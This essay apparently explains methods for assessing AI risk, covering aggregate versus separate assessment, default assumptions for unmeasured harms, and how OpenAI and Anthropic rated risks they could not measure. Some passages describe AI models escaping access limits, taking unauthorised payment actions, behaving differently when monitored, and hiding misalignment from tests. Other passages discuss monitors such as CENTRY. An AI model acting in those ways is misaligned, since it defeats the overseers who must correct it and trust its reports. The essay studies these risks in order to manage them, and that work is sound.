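| Misuse | Capability, external access, severity of the misuse, weak safeguards |
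| Organisational failure | Capability, external access, organisational vulnerability, weak safeguards |
| Competitive deployment | Capability, external access, competitive pressure, weak safeguards |

The pathways can affect each other. For instance, competition may weaken safeguards, and a criminal may use an autonomous agent. But Sienicki and Sienicki say this does not justify combining the pathways into "one universal risk equation". If an assessor multiplied all the factors together to get a single score, a chatbot that only answers questions would score close to zero because it has almost no autonomy, even if it gave a poisoner accurate instructions. The misuse pathway avoids this mistake because it does not include autonomy as a factor.

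However, the model doesn't produce estimates. Each pathway's score is an unspecified function of its factors, with no agreed scale for autonomy or misalignment. Sienicki and Sienicki write the combined score as another function, Φ, which they call a placeholder. Defining Φ would require compatible scores and an account of how the pathways overlap. An assessor can therefore use the model to check that they have asked about the right factors, but not to determine which pathway is the most dangerous.

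### How an average can hide a disaster

Suppose a company tolerates at most a 1% yearly chance of disaster from any one mechanism. It estimates the chance at 0.1% for each of three mechanisms and 3% for a fourth. The average is about 0.8%, so a manager who sees only the average may approve a system that breaks the company's rule.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a low risk of cyberattack cannot make up for a high risk of something else. According to CSET, developers must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, then compare the estimates with risk tiers they set in advance.

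This is a good objection to averaging, but a weaker one to aggregate assessment, because a limit on the total would also have caught the 3%. Few analysts would deliberately average such numbers. A verbal summary such as "overall risk: moderate" is a more realistic problem, because it could describe four moderate dangers or one severe danger and three trivial ones.

### One improvement, several dangers

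One argument for assessing AI as a whole is that general progress may improve many of its abilities at once. Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities. Ball says Mythos was about on trend for a model of its size and computing power. If he is right, its hacking skill came largely from general progress, which probably made it better at other things too.

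Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that developers are applying the techniques they refined on software engineering to the life sciences. A jump in hacking ability this year may therefore be a warning about biology next year, which a biosecurity team would miss if it looked only at its own test results. Sienicki and Sienicki use their table to argue against a single equation, but it also supports this argument because capability, external access and weak safeguards appear in all four rows.

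Competition between developers is another common driver, and MIT lists it among the most severe risks in its Delphi study.

Even when AI capabilities rise together, the risks can rise at different rates. A hacker can run a model's code and see at once whether it works. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as information, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that doing better on an information task does not establish success in a laboratory. Defences also differ in speed, since a company may be able to fix a software flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes months.

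Assessors can account for a common driver without merging the risks. They can forecast capability once and use the forecast in each separate estimate. This works only if the teams share their results. That is a modest requirement, but a company organised by domain could easily neglect it.

### Decisions that people make only once

A developer cannot publish a model's weights for doctors while keeping them from criminals, so the single decision to publish has consequences for every mechanism. If separate teams each assess one mechanism, they can get that decision wrong even if each team's estimate is correct.

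Suppose releasing a model would bring $100 million in benefits, and four teams each assess a different mechanism of harm. Each team expects $40 million of harm from its mechanism, with no overlap between them. Each compares its $40 million with the full $100 million and approves the release, even though the total expected harm is $160 million.

Measures that reduce one danger can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether the risk of AI systems seizing power can be lowered without raising the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also more useful to a terrorist. A team that works only on misalignment would see only the first effect and might call the change an improvement.

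Supporters of separate assessment can reply that one decision may rest on several findings. A surgeon can cancel an operation because of the patient's heart without combining heart and kidney findings into one score. Developers also usually have options between full release and none. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined an effort to fix the security flaws the model had found. To choose a partial release like this, a developer has to know which danger it is trying to limit.

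But these replies don't help much with the four teams. Somebody has to add up the harms before comparing them with the benefits, and no single team has that job.

### Structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse overlooks structural causes, such as incentives that lead competent, well-meaning people to take harmful actions. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a colleague, illustrates this with a 2018 crash. Engineers at Uber had disabled an emergency brake in a self-driving car because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles, and the car then killed someone.

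AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without malfunctioning or falling into the wrong hands. If better data analysis allowed states to find each other's hidden launch sites, each would worry about losing its ability to retaliate and might be tempted to strike first.

Whittlestone and her colleague compare reducing AI risk to preventing avalanches. When many hikers could start one, closing the steep trails may be more effective than stopping each hiker. Similarly, a regulator who examines AI risks one developer at a time may miss the competition that pushes all developers to cut corners.

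Structural risk does not rule out assessing AI hazards separately. Whittlestone and her colleague present structure mainly as a perspective that people can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so they see little sense in asking what share of AI risk is "structural". An assessor can still ask how much competition adds to the risk of a particular accident. In a later comment on their post, one of the two wrote that such categories mostly add confusion, because harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

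A list of disasters will leave out slow harms because no single event marks when the damage occurs. Normal Tech points out that people click through to news sites much less often from chatbots than from search engines, which speeds up the decline of traditional journalism. It borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's term "accumulative risk" for this gradual erosion of a society's resilience.

Analysts can nevertheless break slow harms into parts. Chin models pathways for risks that include gradual loss of control. *Expert Assessment* (2025) separates AI's systemic environmental risks into structural conditions, mechanisms that amplify the harm, and impacts. For journalism, the condition might be that newspapers depend on advertisements. The mechanism might be that chatbots keep readers away from those advertisements, and the impact might be that towns lose their local reporters. Researchers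 could measure each of these.

An assessor does have to leave room for slow harms in the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki call an outcome existential if humans die out, civilisation collapses for good, or people permanently lose influence over their future. They write the probability as:

chance of catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

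Suppose the chance of a sudden catastrophe is 10% and one such catastrophe in 20 leads to a permanent loss. The chance of permanent loss from a sudden catastrophe is then 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually hand over control for good, the total is 1.5%, and an assessor who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

### When the parts of a system fail together

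If ten hospitals each use a different AI system to schedule operations and one system fails, the other nine hospitals can take that hospital's patients. But if all ten use the same model, one fault could stop operations at all of them. Ten separate assessments would each underestimate that harm, because each would assume that the other nine hospitals were open.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) identifies the widespread adoption of one model as a source of systemic risk. After comparing definitions from finance, nuclear safety and other fields, it concludes that collective harm can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. The hospitals' expected losses can still be added, but only if the estimate for each hospital accounts for failures at the others.

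An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends the criticism to AI governance in general. It argues that companies reduce the hazards in the components they control without checking whether their efforts together reduce harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed almost 1,400 people. The authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood control system around New Orleans, but the essay blames the deaths on depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure as well as the failed levee. It recommends starting from a harm and working back to everything that contributes to it.

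This is a strong argument against dividing a risk by component, but analysts also work back from a harm when they draw a fault tree, and the tree can include closed clinics and missing buses as well as levees. Nor does Katrina show that it would have been wrong to repair the levees first. Judging that would require comparing how many lives stronger levees and better public services would each have saved, which means looking at them separately.

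### Risks that nobody owns

Any list of risks can omit some, and its writers may have reasons to omit them. Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human) compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the risks that are filtered out "orphan risks".

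His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, rated it on a scale from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity. The 2025 version covered only severe harms, those that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies and misuse investigations, which have no published thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework again covered much of the same danger, under the name "harmful manipulation". The company wrote that framework in response to Californian and European law.

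Maynard sees little evidence that the danger suddenly grew in between. He thinks regulators had instead begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* reports that policymakers often give immediate attention to AI risks connected with cybersecurity and national security, but treat fairness, jobs and concentration of power with far less urgency.

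Supporters of aggregate assessment can cite this history, because a company that had to answer for all the harm from its models could not exclude manipulation by removing a heading. But an overall estimate would not guarantee that anyone had thought about manipulation. As in the car experiment, people may put too little under "everything else". A reader given only a total could not check whether the estimators had included manipulation.

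OpenAI's documents include manipulation again because regulators required a separate entry for it. To address orphan risks, Maynard proposes redefining risk as a threat to something people value, so that a loss of public trust can count even if nobody dies. Orphan risks are therefore a better argument against letting companies choose which risks to list than against having lists at all.

### Separate estimates, then a joint review

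A middle position is to estimate each mechanism separately and then examine the results together. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Separate assessment suits analysis, where experts need narrow questions. People need a wider view when they plan what to cover and when they evaluate whether the risks are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues organise the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly, using categories that help to analyse different mechanisms but may overlap.

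The joint review should add to each team's work, and it can do so by asking what several estimates have in common. Suppose a cybersecurity team and a biosecurity team each rate their danger as low because the same monitoring program would catch an attack. Each estimate may be reasonable, but one fault in the program would expose the company to both dangers. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that adding checks provides little assurance if the checks share a model, data source or mistaken assumption.

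Reviewers can also notice when a safeguard improves the total while making one team's figures look worse. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 100 contain a catastrophe. Humanity recovers from 90 of these catastrophes and suffers a permanent loss in the other ten. A new safeguard prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the permanent ones:

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
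| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophes | 100 | 38 |
| Permanent losses | 10 | 8 |
| Share of catastrophes followed by recovery | 90% | 79% |

A team that measured only recovery would conclude that the safeguard had done harm, although there are fewer catastrophes and fewer permanent losses.

The reviewers have to rely heavily on judgement, since nobody has filled in a formula like Φ. Their judgement will have the usual biases, and a review at the end of a long process can become a formality. The reviewers also need the authority to delay a release.

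If the people who drew up the list also review it for gaps, they may overlook the same dangers again. Outsiders with different expertise, such as nurses or election officials, are more likely to notice them. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research on how companies' routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want them to find.

The full procedure is unnecessary for some decisions:

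| Decision | Suitable assessment |
| --- | --- |
| How to divide money between AI and pandemics | An overall estimate that deals with the overlap |
| Which of two safeguards against hacking to build | A separate assessment of hacking |
| Whether a model exceeds a limit for biological risk | A separate assessment of biological risk |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | Separate assessments followed by a joint review |

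### Setting a misuse safeguard

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its model should refuse detailed questions about growing viruses. It needs to know how much the model adds to what people can learn from textbooks, who would use the help, and how many legitimate researchers the refusals would obstruct. An assessment of biological misuse can cover all three questions.

A developer can't tell from an overall estimate of AI risk, whether it is 2% or 20%, how strictly to limit virologists' use of its model. The estimate might even mislead the developer. If most of the estimated danger comes from systems escaping human control, a high figure could seem to justify strict limits on virologists that would do nothing about the main problem.

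The separate assessment could still miss side effects. If the developer trains the model to overrule its users whenever it suspects harm, the model may become harder to correct in other situations. In a quick joint review, reviewers could suggest a filter outside the model instead, which would leave the model unchanged.

### Deciding whether to pause a training run

Suppose that a training run is half finished when staff discover that the model sometimes gets around its limits on internet access. A pause would delay every danger that depends on the finished model, from escape to misuse. It would also have a single set of drawbacks, including idle computers, delayed benefits and perhaps an advantage for a less careful rival. An aggregate assessment therefore suits this decision better than it suits the choice of a misuse safeguard.

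A company deciding whether to pause should estimate the total harm that pausing would prevent, not the total risk from AI, because a pause won't make models that other companies have already released any less dangerous. If AI causes $10 billion of expected harm a year and the pause would prevent $50 million of it, the company should compare the cost of the pause with the $50 million.

Sometimes one mechanism is enough to decide whether to pause. If the model might escape tonight, the staff don't need to wait for an estimate of its effect on elections. That estimate could change their decision only if pausing would itself cause serious harm, for example by helping the rival.

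The company also has to decide when to resume, which is much easier if it has assessed the mechanisms separately. If it stopped because the model could get around its isolation, it can repair the isolation and restart once tests show that the repair works. Had it stopped over an overall risk estimate of 10%, it would have no obvious repair to make and no test for deciding when to restart.

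## What can be said when a relevant property has not been measured?

When assessors have no figure for one mechanism, the easiest course is to leave it out of the total, which implicitly counts its harm as zero. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of how the EPA assesses risks, describes this error in the agency's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste. If a chemical has been studied too little to estimate how strongly it causes cancer, the agency gives it no potency figure, and it has "no weight in decision-making". At a waste site with many chemicals, the estimated risk may come almost entirely from the few that have been tested.

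For harms other than cancer, the agency's rule can set a strict limit for a chemical with moderate gaps in the evidence but no limit for one with even less evidence. The agency typically starts from a dose that had no visible effect on animals and divides it by a factor for each gap, such as 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats. In practice, if the combined factor would exceed 3,000, the agency sets no safe dose.

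The council calls these unstated assumptions "missing defaults". They do the most damage when someone is choosing a substitute. A manufacturer who replaces a tested chemical with an untested one seems to have removed a risk, as does a company that replaces a well-studied AI system with a new one.

### Two systems and one unknown

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents to handle its payments. In the invented figures below, one unit is $1 million of expected harm per year, and each harm is counted in only one row.

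| Mechanism | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber misuse | 6 | 3 |
| Unauthorised action | 1 | Unmeasured, between 0.5 and 12 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | Between 5.5 and 17 |

The lower bound of 0.5 comes from mistakes B's existing customers have reported. The upper bound comes from a cap on the money B can move in a year. The bounds show that B might be nearly twice as dangerous as A, whereas leaving the cell blank would give B a total of 5 and make it look much safer than A.

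B's known harms add up to 5, so the two systems tie if the unknown is exactly 4, which is called the switching value. B is the better choice if the unknown is lower than that, and A is better if it is higher. Two experts who disagree over whether the figure is 6 or 10 don't need to resolve their disagreement to choose between the systems, because they would both choose A.

Bounds are sometimes enough to settle a comparison. If A's total were 20, B would be safer even at its upper bound, and if A's total were 5, A would be safer even with B at its lower bound. But bounds are reliable only if the facts behind them are correct. For example, an agent that found a way around the payment cap could do more than $12 million of damage.

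Ranges also become less useful as the number of unknowns grows. The council considered replacing every default with a range of plausible assumptions, but warned that the resulting estimates could be too broad to help anyone choose. Adding the upper bounds doesn't solve this, because the total is right only if every unknown takes its worst plausible value at once. According to the EPA, adding cautious risk estimates for the chemicals in a mixture overstates the total risk by a factor of two to five.

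To choose between A and B, the company has to put something in the empty cell, at least implicitly:

| Value for B's unauthorised action | B's total | Safer system (A totals 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, by leaving the cell blank | 5 | B |
| 0.5, the lower bound | 5.5 | B |
| 1, copied from A | 6 | B |
| 3.6, the average if every doubling is equally likely | 8.6 | B |
| 6.25, the average if every value is equally likely | 11.25 | A |
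| 12, the upper bound | 17 | A |

The two averages use the same bounds but different assumptions about the values between them. If every value between 0.5 and 12 is equally likely, there is a 70% chance that the unknown exceeds 4. If every doubling is equally likely, so that the unknown has the same chance of lying between 1 and 2 as between 4 and 8, that chance is 35%. The two assumptions favour different systems, though both sound like admissions of ignorance, so an assessor who reports only that "we assumed nothing about the unknown" has still made a choice that affects the comparison.

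### Default assumptions

A default assumption is a value chosen in advance for use when a measurement is missing. The EPA (2025) has published the main defaults it uses to assess new chemicals. According to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), the agency may need one when it doesn't know what containers a chemical is transported in, or how much of it remains in the equipment before cleaning.

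Other defaults fill gaps that direct observation cannot close. For example, the EPA assumes that a chemical that causes cancer in rats may also cause it in people. One member of the council's committee objected to describing such assumptions as what assessors use when they run out of data. Decades of evidence support many of these assumptions, so an assessor who drops one for a particular chemical needs evidence that outweighs that support.

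The committee recommended replacing a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior". For example, the usual combined factor for differences between animals and people, and among people, is 100. The EPA reduced it to 66 for boron, using data on how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove boron. A scientist at an environmental group worried that the agency might in future abandon a default on very little evidence. The opposite danger is that a default stays in place because nobody has said what evidence would be enough to replace it.

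If a regulator set a default of 6 units for any payment agent that had not been tested for unauthorised action, B would total 11 and the company would choose A. The default would save time and stop the seller of B from picking a flattering number. But it would be wrong for most agents, some of which are much safer than 6 units implies and others much less safe. Because 6 is above the switching value, the regulator would also in effect have made the company's choice.

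The same default can also favour one side of a comparison. The council advises applying defaults consistently when comparing chemicals, which makes their errors more likely to be similar. Consistency doesn't help with A and B, because only B needs the default.

### Proxies and read-across

A proxy is something measurable that tends to rise and fall with the property of interest. For instance, toxicologists have found that a chemical's power to cause cancer correlates with the dose that kills animals quickly, so a short test can roughly predict the result of a much longer one.

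For B, the proxy might be the time it works without supervision. Suppose that among agents already tested, unauthorised actions cause about half a unit of harm for each hour per day that an agent works unsupervised, and that nearly all the agents fall within two units of this estimate. B works unsupervised for six hours a day, which suggests a harm of 3 units, with a range of 1 to 5. The proxy has narrowed the range a great deal, but the range still includes the switching value.

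The proxy may also stop predicting the danger once people rely on it. If buyers reject agents that work alone for six hours, B's developer can have a person click "approve" every hour without reading anything, which improves the proxy without reducing the danger.

Read-across takes the value from a similar case. Suppose B uses the same language model as a third agent, which scored 2 for unauthorised action. Using that score, B totals 7 and beats A. But the two agents must be alike in whatever causes the harm, and sharing a model may not be enough. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face breach showed how much a model's behaviour can change with its software and instructions. If the third agent had no access to payments, its score is weak evidence about B. The committee on flame retardants faced the same question of similarity when it divided that family into subclasses.

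The National Research Council suggests a more systematic version for chemicals that nobody has tested adequately. The assessor starts with the range of potencies among all tested chemicals, including the share with no effect. She narrows this range first by looking only at chemicals with a similar structure, then by using short-term tests, and finally, where possible, by comparing the chemical with well-understood close relatives. The range of possible potencies for an untested chemical therefore starts wide and narrows as evidence comes in.

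An assessor could do this for B by looking at tested payment agents with similar permissions. Suppose there are 40, of which 28 average 2 units and 12 average 10. B probably belongs to the safer group, but the average for all 40 is 4.4, which puts B's total at 9.4, slightly above A's. An assessor who wanted to minimise expected harm would therefore pick A, even though B is more likely to be the safer system.

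The main weakness is that tested cases are rarely a random sample. If toxicologists chose chemicals for long-term tests because those chemicals already looked dangerous, applying the results to other chemicals will overestimate the danger. AI developers may test their most capable systems most thoroughly, which would make ordinary ones look too dangerous, or they may publish mainly favorable results, which would make systems look too safe. The council also expected its full scheme to take 10 to 20 years to develop, and thought there were too few data to begin on many important harms, such as damage to the immune system.

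### Inferring a hidden property from behaviour

Once a system is running, its operator can estimate a hidden property from what the system does. Suppose 10% of agents like B have a tendency to exceed their permissions. An agent with the tendency produces a suspicious log entry in 40% of weeks, and one without it in 5% of weeks. After one suspicious week, the probability that B has the tendency is:

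(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 47%

A second suspicious week, if independent of the first, raises the probability to 88%. A run of quiet weeks would lower it only if the agent behaves the same way when it detects monitoring.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a much more elaborate version of this calculation. Their monitoring program has access to an AI system's inputs and actions, but not its internal workings. It predicts the next interaction, measures the error, and adjusts its estimates of hidden conditions that could explain that error. It then updates its own model and predicts again. To help distinguish temporary anomalies from lasting problems, one of the hidden conditions changes quickly and represents the current interaction, while three others change slowly and represent risk from the system's data, hardware and model.

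If the estimated risk from one component goes over its budget, the program can restrict that component, for example by limiting computing power or replacing the model. The underlying equation is simple:

total risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from the model

Banerjee and Raju describe the split as "operational". They don't claim that the three parts are causally independent, or that behaviour alone can show how much each contributes. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. It may have learned them from bad data, or it may have garbled good data. Someone who sees only the answers could attribute a total of 9 units as 7 to the data and 2 to the model, or the other way round. If the harm arises from the combination of the two, users of CENTRY assign it to one or both by a procedure they adopt in advance.

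Banerjee and Raju want to tie the estimates to real causes by building a database that links behaviour to causes that investigators have established through experiments, audits or studies of incidents. A new inference would enter the database provisionally and become a training example only after further evidence supported it, so that the program would not learn from its own guesses. The database would probably start small, and building a good one might be harder than writing the program.

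CENTRY also divides risk differently from a list of mechanisms. Bad data could increase both manipulation and unauthorised action, so an operator who knows that data are the problem knows what to replace, but not which harm to expect. The basic equation omits tools, human oversight and contact between several AI systems, although Banerjee and Raju allow users to add them. An operator would have needed those additions to represent the Hugging Face breach.

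The company also could not simply copy a CENTRY rating into B's empty cell. The ratings are scores on a normalised scale, and converting them into dollars would require evidence about how much harm systems with a given score cause. The method also needs a system that is already operating. It suits a company that can try B on small payments and withdraw it quickly, but not one whose first serious accident would be a disaster.

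### Mechanisms that nobody has listed

The company at least knows that B might act without authorisation, but a mechanism nobody has thought of has no row in the table. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, distinguish events people have observed, events they have only imagined, and events no one has imagined. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

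One proposed remedy is for an organisation to write a detailed story of a hypothetical AI catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and the losses it would cause, while keeping track of real events. The organisation combines these estimates into a revised figure for that kind of risk, publishes the story and the figure, and begins another story. Each round describes some events that no one had imagined before.

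American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. No such attack had happened in any city, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected area. The request was mainly about losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, and an insurer can't work out the probability of an AI catastrophe from a list of its policies.

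Detail also makes a story less probable. An attack on one street corner at 11 in the morning is far less likely than an attack somewhere in the country this year, so underwriters have to decide what class of events each story represents and make sure the classes don't overlap before anyone adds them up. Detail also tends to raise people's estimates, as the experiments on unpacking found. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency, because a specialist has to put a number on each implausible story. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which should prevent writers from assessing their own stories, but a vivid story may still raise the underwriters' estimates.

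Their case rests on a mathematical model in which adding imagined events to the historical record improves the estimates under certain assumptions, including that no imagined event is ever forgotten. The process can't measure how many events remain unimagined. If a new team of writers keeps coming up with mechanisms that earlier teams missed, the list is incomplete. If the new team adds nothing, the list may be nearly complete, or the teams may have drawn on the same sources.

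Leaving a mechanism off the list matters less in some comparisons than in others. If the mechanism would add 3 units to both A and B, the company will underestimate both totals but still choose the right system. The company is more likely to choose wrongly if one system has many more permissions than the other, because a mechanism nobody has imagined will probably not affect the two equally.

### What a measurement is worth

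The company could also pay for a test of B. Suppose it thinks every value between 0.5 and 12 equally likely. Without a test it will choose A and expect 9 units of harm. A perfect test has a 70% chance of showing that the unknown is above 4, in which case the company chooses A anyway and has gained nothing. There is a 30% chance (3.5 ÷ 11.5) that the unknown is below 4. The company would then switch to B and save between 0 and 3.5 units, or 1.75 on average. The expected saving is:

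(3.5 ÷ 11.5) × 1.75 = 0.53 units

Perfect measurement is therefore worth about $530,000 for each year the company uses the system. A test that costs $1 million isn't worthwhile for one year of use but would be for three. If a hundred companies face the same choice, the test is worth $53 million a year to them together, even though none would pay for it to guide a single year's choice. That is a good reason for a regulator or an industry body to fund it.

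The calculation also shows that the company only needs to know whether the unknown is above or below 4, so a test that shows only this is worth as much as an exact measurement. Reliability matters more than precision. A test that gives the right side of 4 in 90% of cases is worth about 0.2 units, but one that does so in 80% of cases is worth nothing. Wrongly switching to B makes the outcome 4 units worse on average, while wrongly staying with A makes it only 1.75 units worse, so with the 80% test the company should stay with A whatever the result.

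Similarly, more research on A would be useless here if it could only move A's total to somewhere between 8 and 10, because B's expected total is 11.25 and the company would still choose A. A measurement is useful to a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. The National Research Council illustrates this with a hypothetical rule against an outdated technology, where a small survey of how many businesses still use the technology might be more useful to the regulator than a large and excellent scientific study.

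The result depends on what the company believed beforehand. If it thinks every doubling is equally likely, it will choose B without a test, and perfect measurement is worth about 1.13 units, more than twice the earlier result. The council lists further obstacles, including the difficulty of predicting how officials will respond to new information, and expects formal calculations to suit only a small share of decisions. For the rest, it recommends explaining in writing what a study could reveal, what people would then do differently, and how much the outcome would improve.

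Waiting for the result also prolongs the harm from the company's present system. If that system causes 12 units of harm a year, each month's delay in switching to A causes an extra 0.25 units, and a two-month test cancels nearly all of the first year's gain. Delays in chemical regulation have been far longer. The EPA began assessing trichloroethylene, a solvent that often contaminates groundwater and is linked to cancer, in the 1980s, and the National Research Council reported in 2009 that the assessment was still unfinished. Officials had to keep making decisions about the solvent during that time.

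### How cautious should the assumption be?

People who agree that a default is necessary still disagree about whether it should be cautious. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson, 1998) describes this division among risk analysts. Some want policymakers to set defaults that favour protecting health and to require substantial evidence before replacing them. Others want scientific consensus to determine the defaults. A committee of the National Academies had split in a similar way a few years earlier. Some members supported "plausible conservatism", which prefers the more protective of the assumptions that scientists find credible. Their opponents replied that arguing over cautious assumptions was a poor substitute for research that would make them unnecessary.

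Research is better where it is possible, as the opponents say, but the company has to choose a payment agent before the research is done. Caution makes sense for A and B because choosing A would lead to at most 3.5 units more harm than necessary, while choosing B could lead to as many as 8. The case for caution is stronger if the harm would be irreversible, if nobody would notice it in time to withdraw the system, or if a better measurement will be available soon. Caution is also easier to justify because A is available and its harms are known. A company with no acceptable alternative would have to consider what it would lose by doing without an agent.

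Caution can also lead an assessor to keep a bad system merely because it is familiar. Suppose the alternative to B is an older agent with a measured total of 15. An assessor who puts B at its upper bound of 17 will keep the older agent, although B is worse only if the unknown exceeds 10. If every value is equally likely, the chance of that is 17%. The comparison is unfair because it uses the worst case for B but the expected harm for the older agent.

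The problem grows when an assessor applies the maximum to everything untested. A chatbot that can only return text and an agent that can make payments would both get 12 for unauthorised action. The scores would give buyers no reason to prefer the chatbot, and a developer who reduced an agent's permissions would get no credit for it. The assessor already knows that the chatbot can't move money, so they should give it a much lower upper bound for that kind of harm, even if nobody has tested its propensities. Only systems with similar permissions, users and safeguards should get the same cautious value.

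The default score also affects which developers test their systems. If an empty cell counts as zero, the developer of a dangerous system is better off not testing it. With a default of 6, a developer who expects a score of 2 has a reason to test and publish, but one who expects 10 does not. The untested systems will then mostly be those above 6, so the default will be too low for them. If the regulator raises it to 9, developers who expect 7 or 8 will publish as well, and the regulator will have reason to expect even higher scores from the rest.

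This argument for a high default assumes that developers can afford the test and can roughly predict its result. If a small company had a safe product but no money for testing, a regulator could not distinguish it from a large company that skipped the test because it expected a bad result. The regulator could pay for the small company's test, or let the company sell to a few customers under close monitoring until there is enough evidence to replace the default.

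## How have AI developers and evaluators treated what they could not measure?

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and other tools to complete tasks for a user. The company did not know whether the agent could help a beginner make a biological weapon. It classified the agent as High in biology and chemistry anyway, and applied the safeguards its framework requires at that level. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the company's definition of High.

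The agent's results on tests of dangerous abilities were similar to those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, so the scores alone don't explain the new rating. OpenAI had filled the gap with a default assumption. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, the same rating for the same reason. NTI, in *Risky Business*, holds up the decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers. (NTI is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

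People who repeat a precautionary rating can easily leave out the reason for it. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk, and wrote that this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had claimed less, because it assigned the rating as a precaution. Anyone who copies such ratings into a risk comparison should record which ones developers measured and which they assumed. Two models can both be rated High, one because novices succeeded with its help and the other because nobody could rule that out. A better test would probably confirm the first rating but might lower the second.

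OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity a year later. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it assigned that level. The August wording could have meant a 1% or a 90% chance that Astra was Critical, so it didn't help rank Astra against another model that might be Critical. It could still be enough to justify safeguards. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a Critical model, they are worth having when the chance that the model is Critical is above 2%, and the developer doesn't need to know how far above.

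### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Precaution is harder to apply to a propensity, because a developer that assumed the worst about its model's intentions might have to stop using the model. Anthropic instead tried to show from indirect evidence that the danger was small.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model known only as "Model 2". Anthropic assesses three dangers separately: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment is the hardest to measure because a misaligned model might conceal the evidence.

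Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a particular situation. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, and if it could influence what the model does. A computation can be misaligned even if the output looks harmless, but honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind the company has reason to think its models probably have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model in a wide range of situations, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in situations so narrow that the company could have missed it.

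The total risk along the pathways that Anthropic considers is the sum of the risks from these three forms, and each of those is a product:

chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic puts no figures on these terms. It makes a verbal claim about most of them:

| Form of misalignment | Existence and expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
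| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Exists, but its expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm from severe forms is low | Likely |

Anthropic completes the argument by claiming that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, that it has considered enough pathways to harm, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

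The three forms need different evidence. If a model misbehaved in most situations, somebody would probably have noticed, so a clean record is informative. It is less informative about misbehavior that occurs only in rare circumstances, so Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that a narrow trigger makes misalignment much safer, because the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Tests would not catch such a model, even though it would misbehave in ordinary use.

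### Four kinds of evidence and one assumption

Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence about hidden, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) relied on similar evidence, but called the danger "sabotage" and set out the argument differently.

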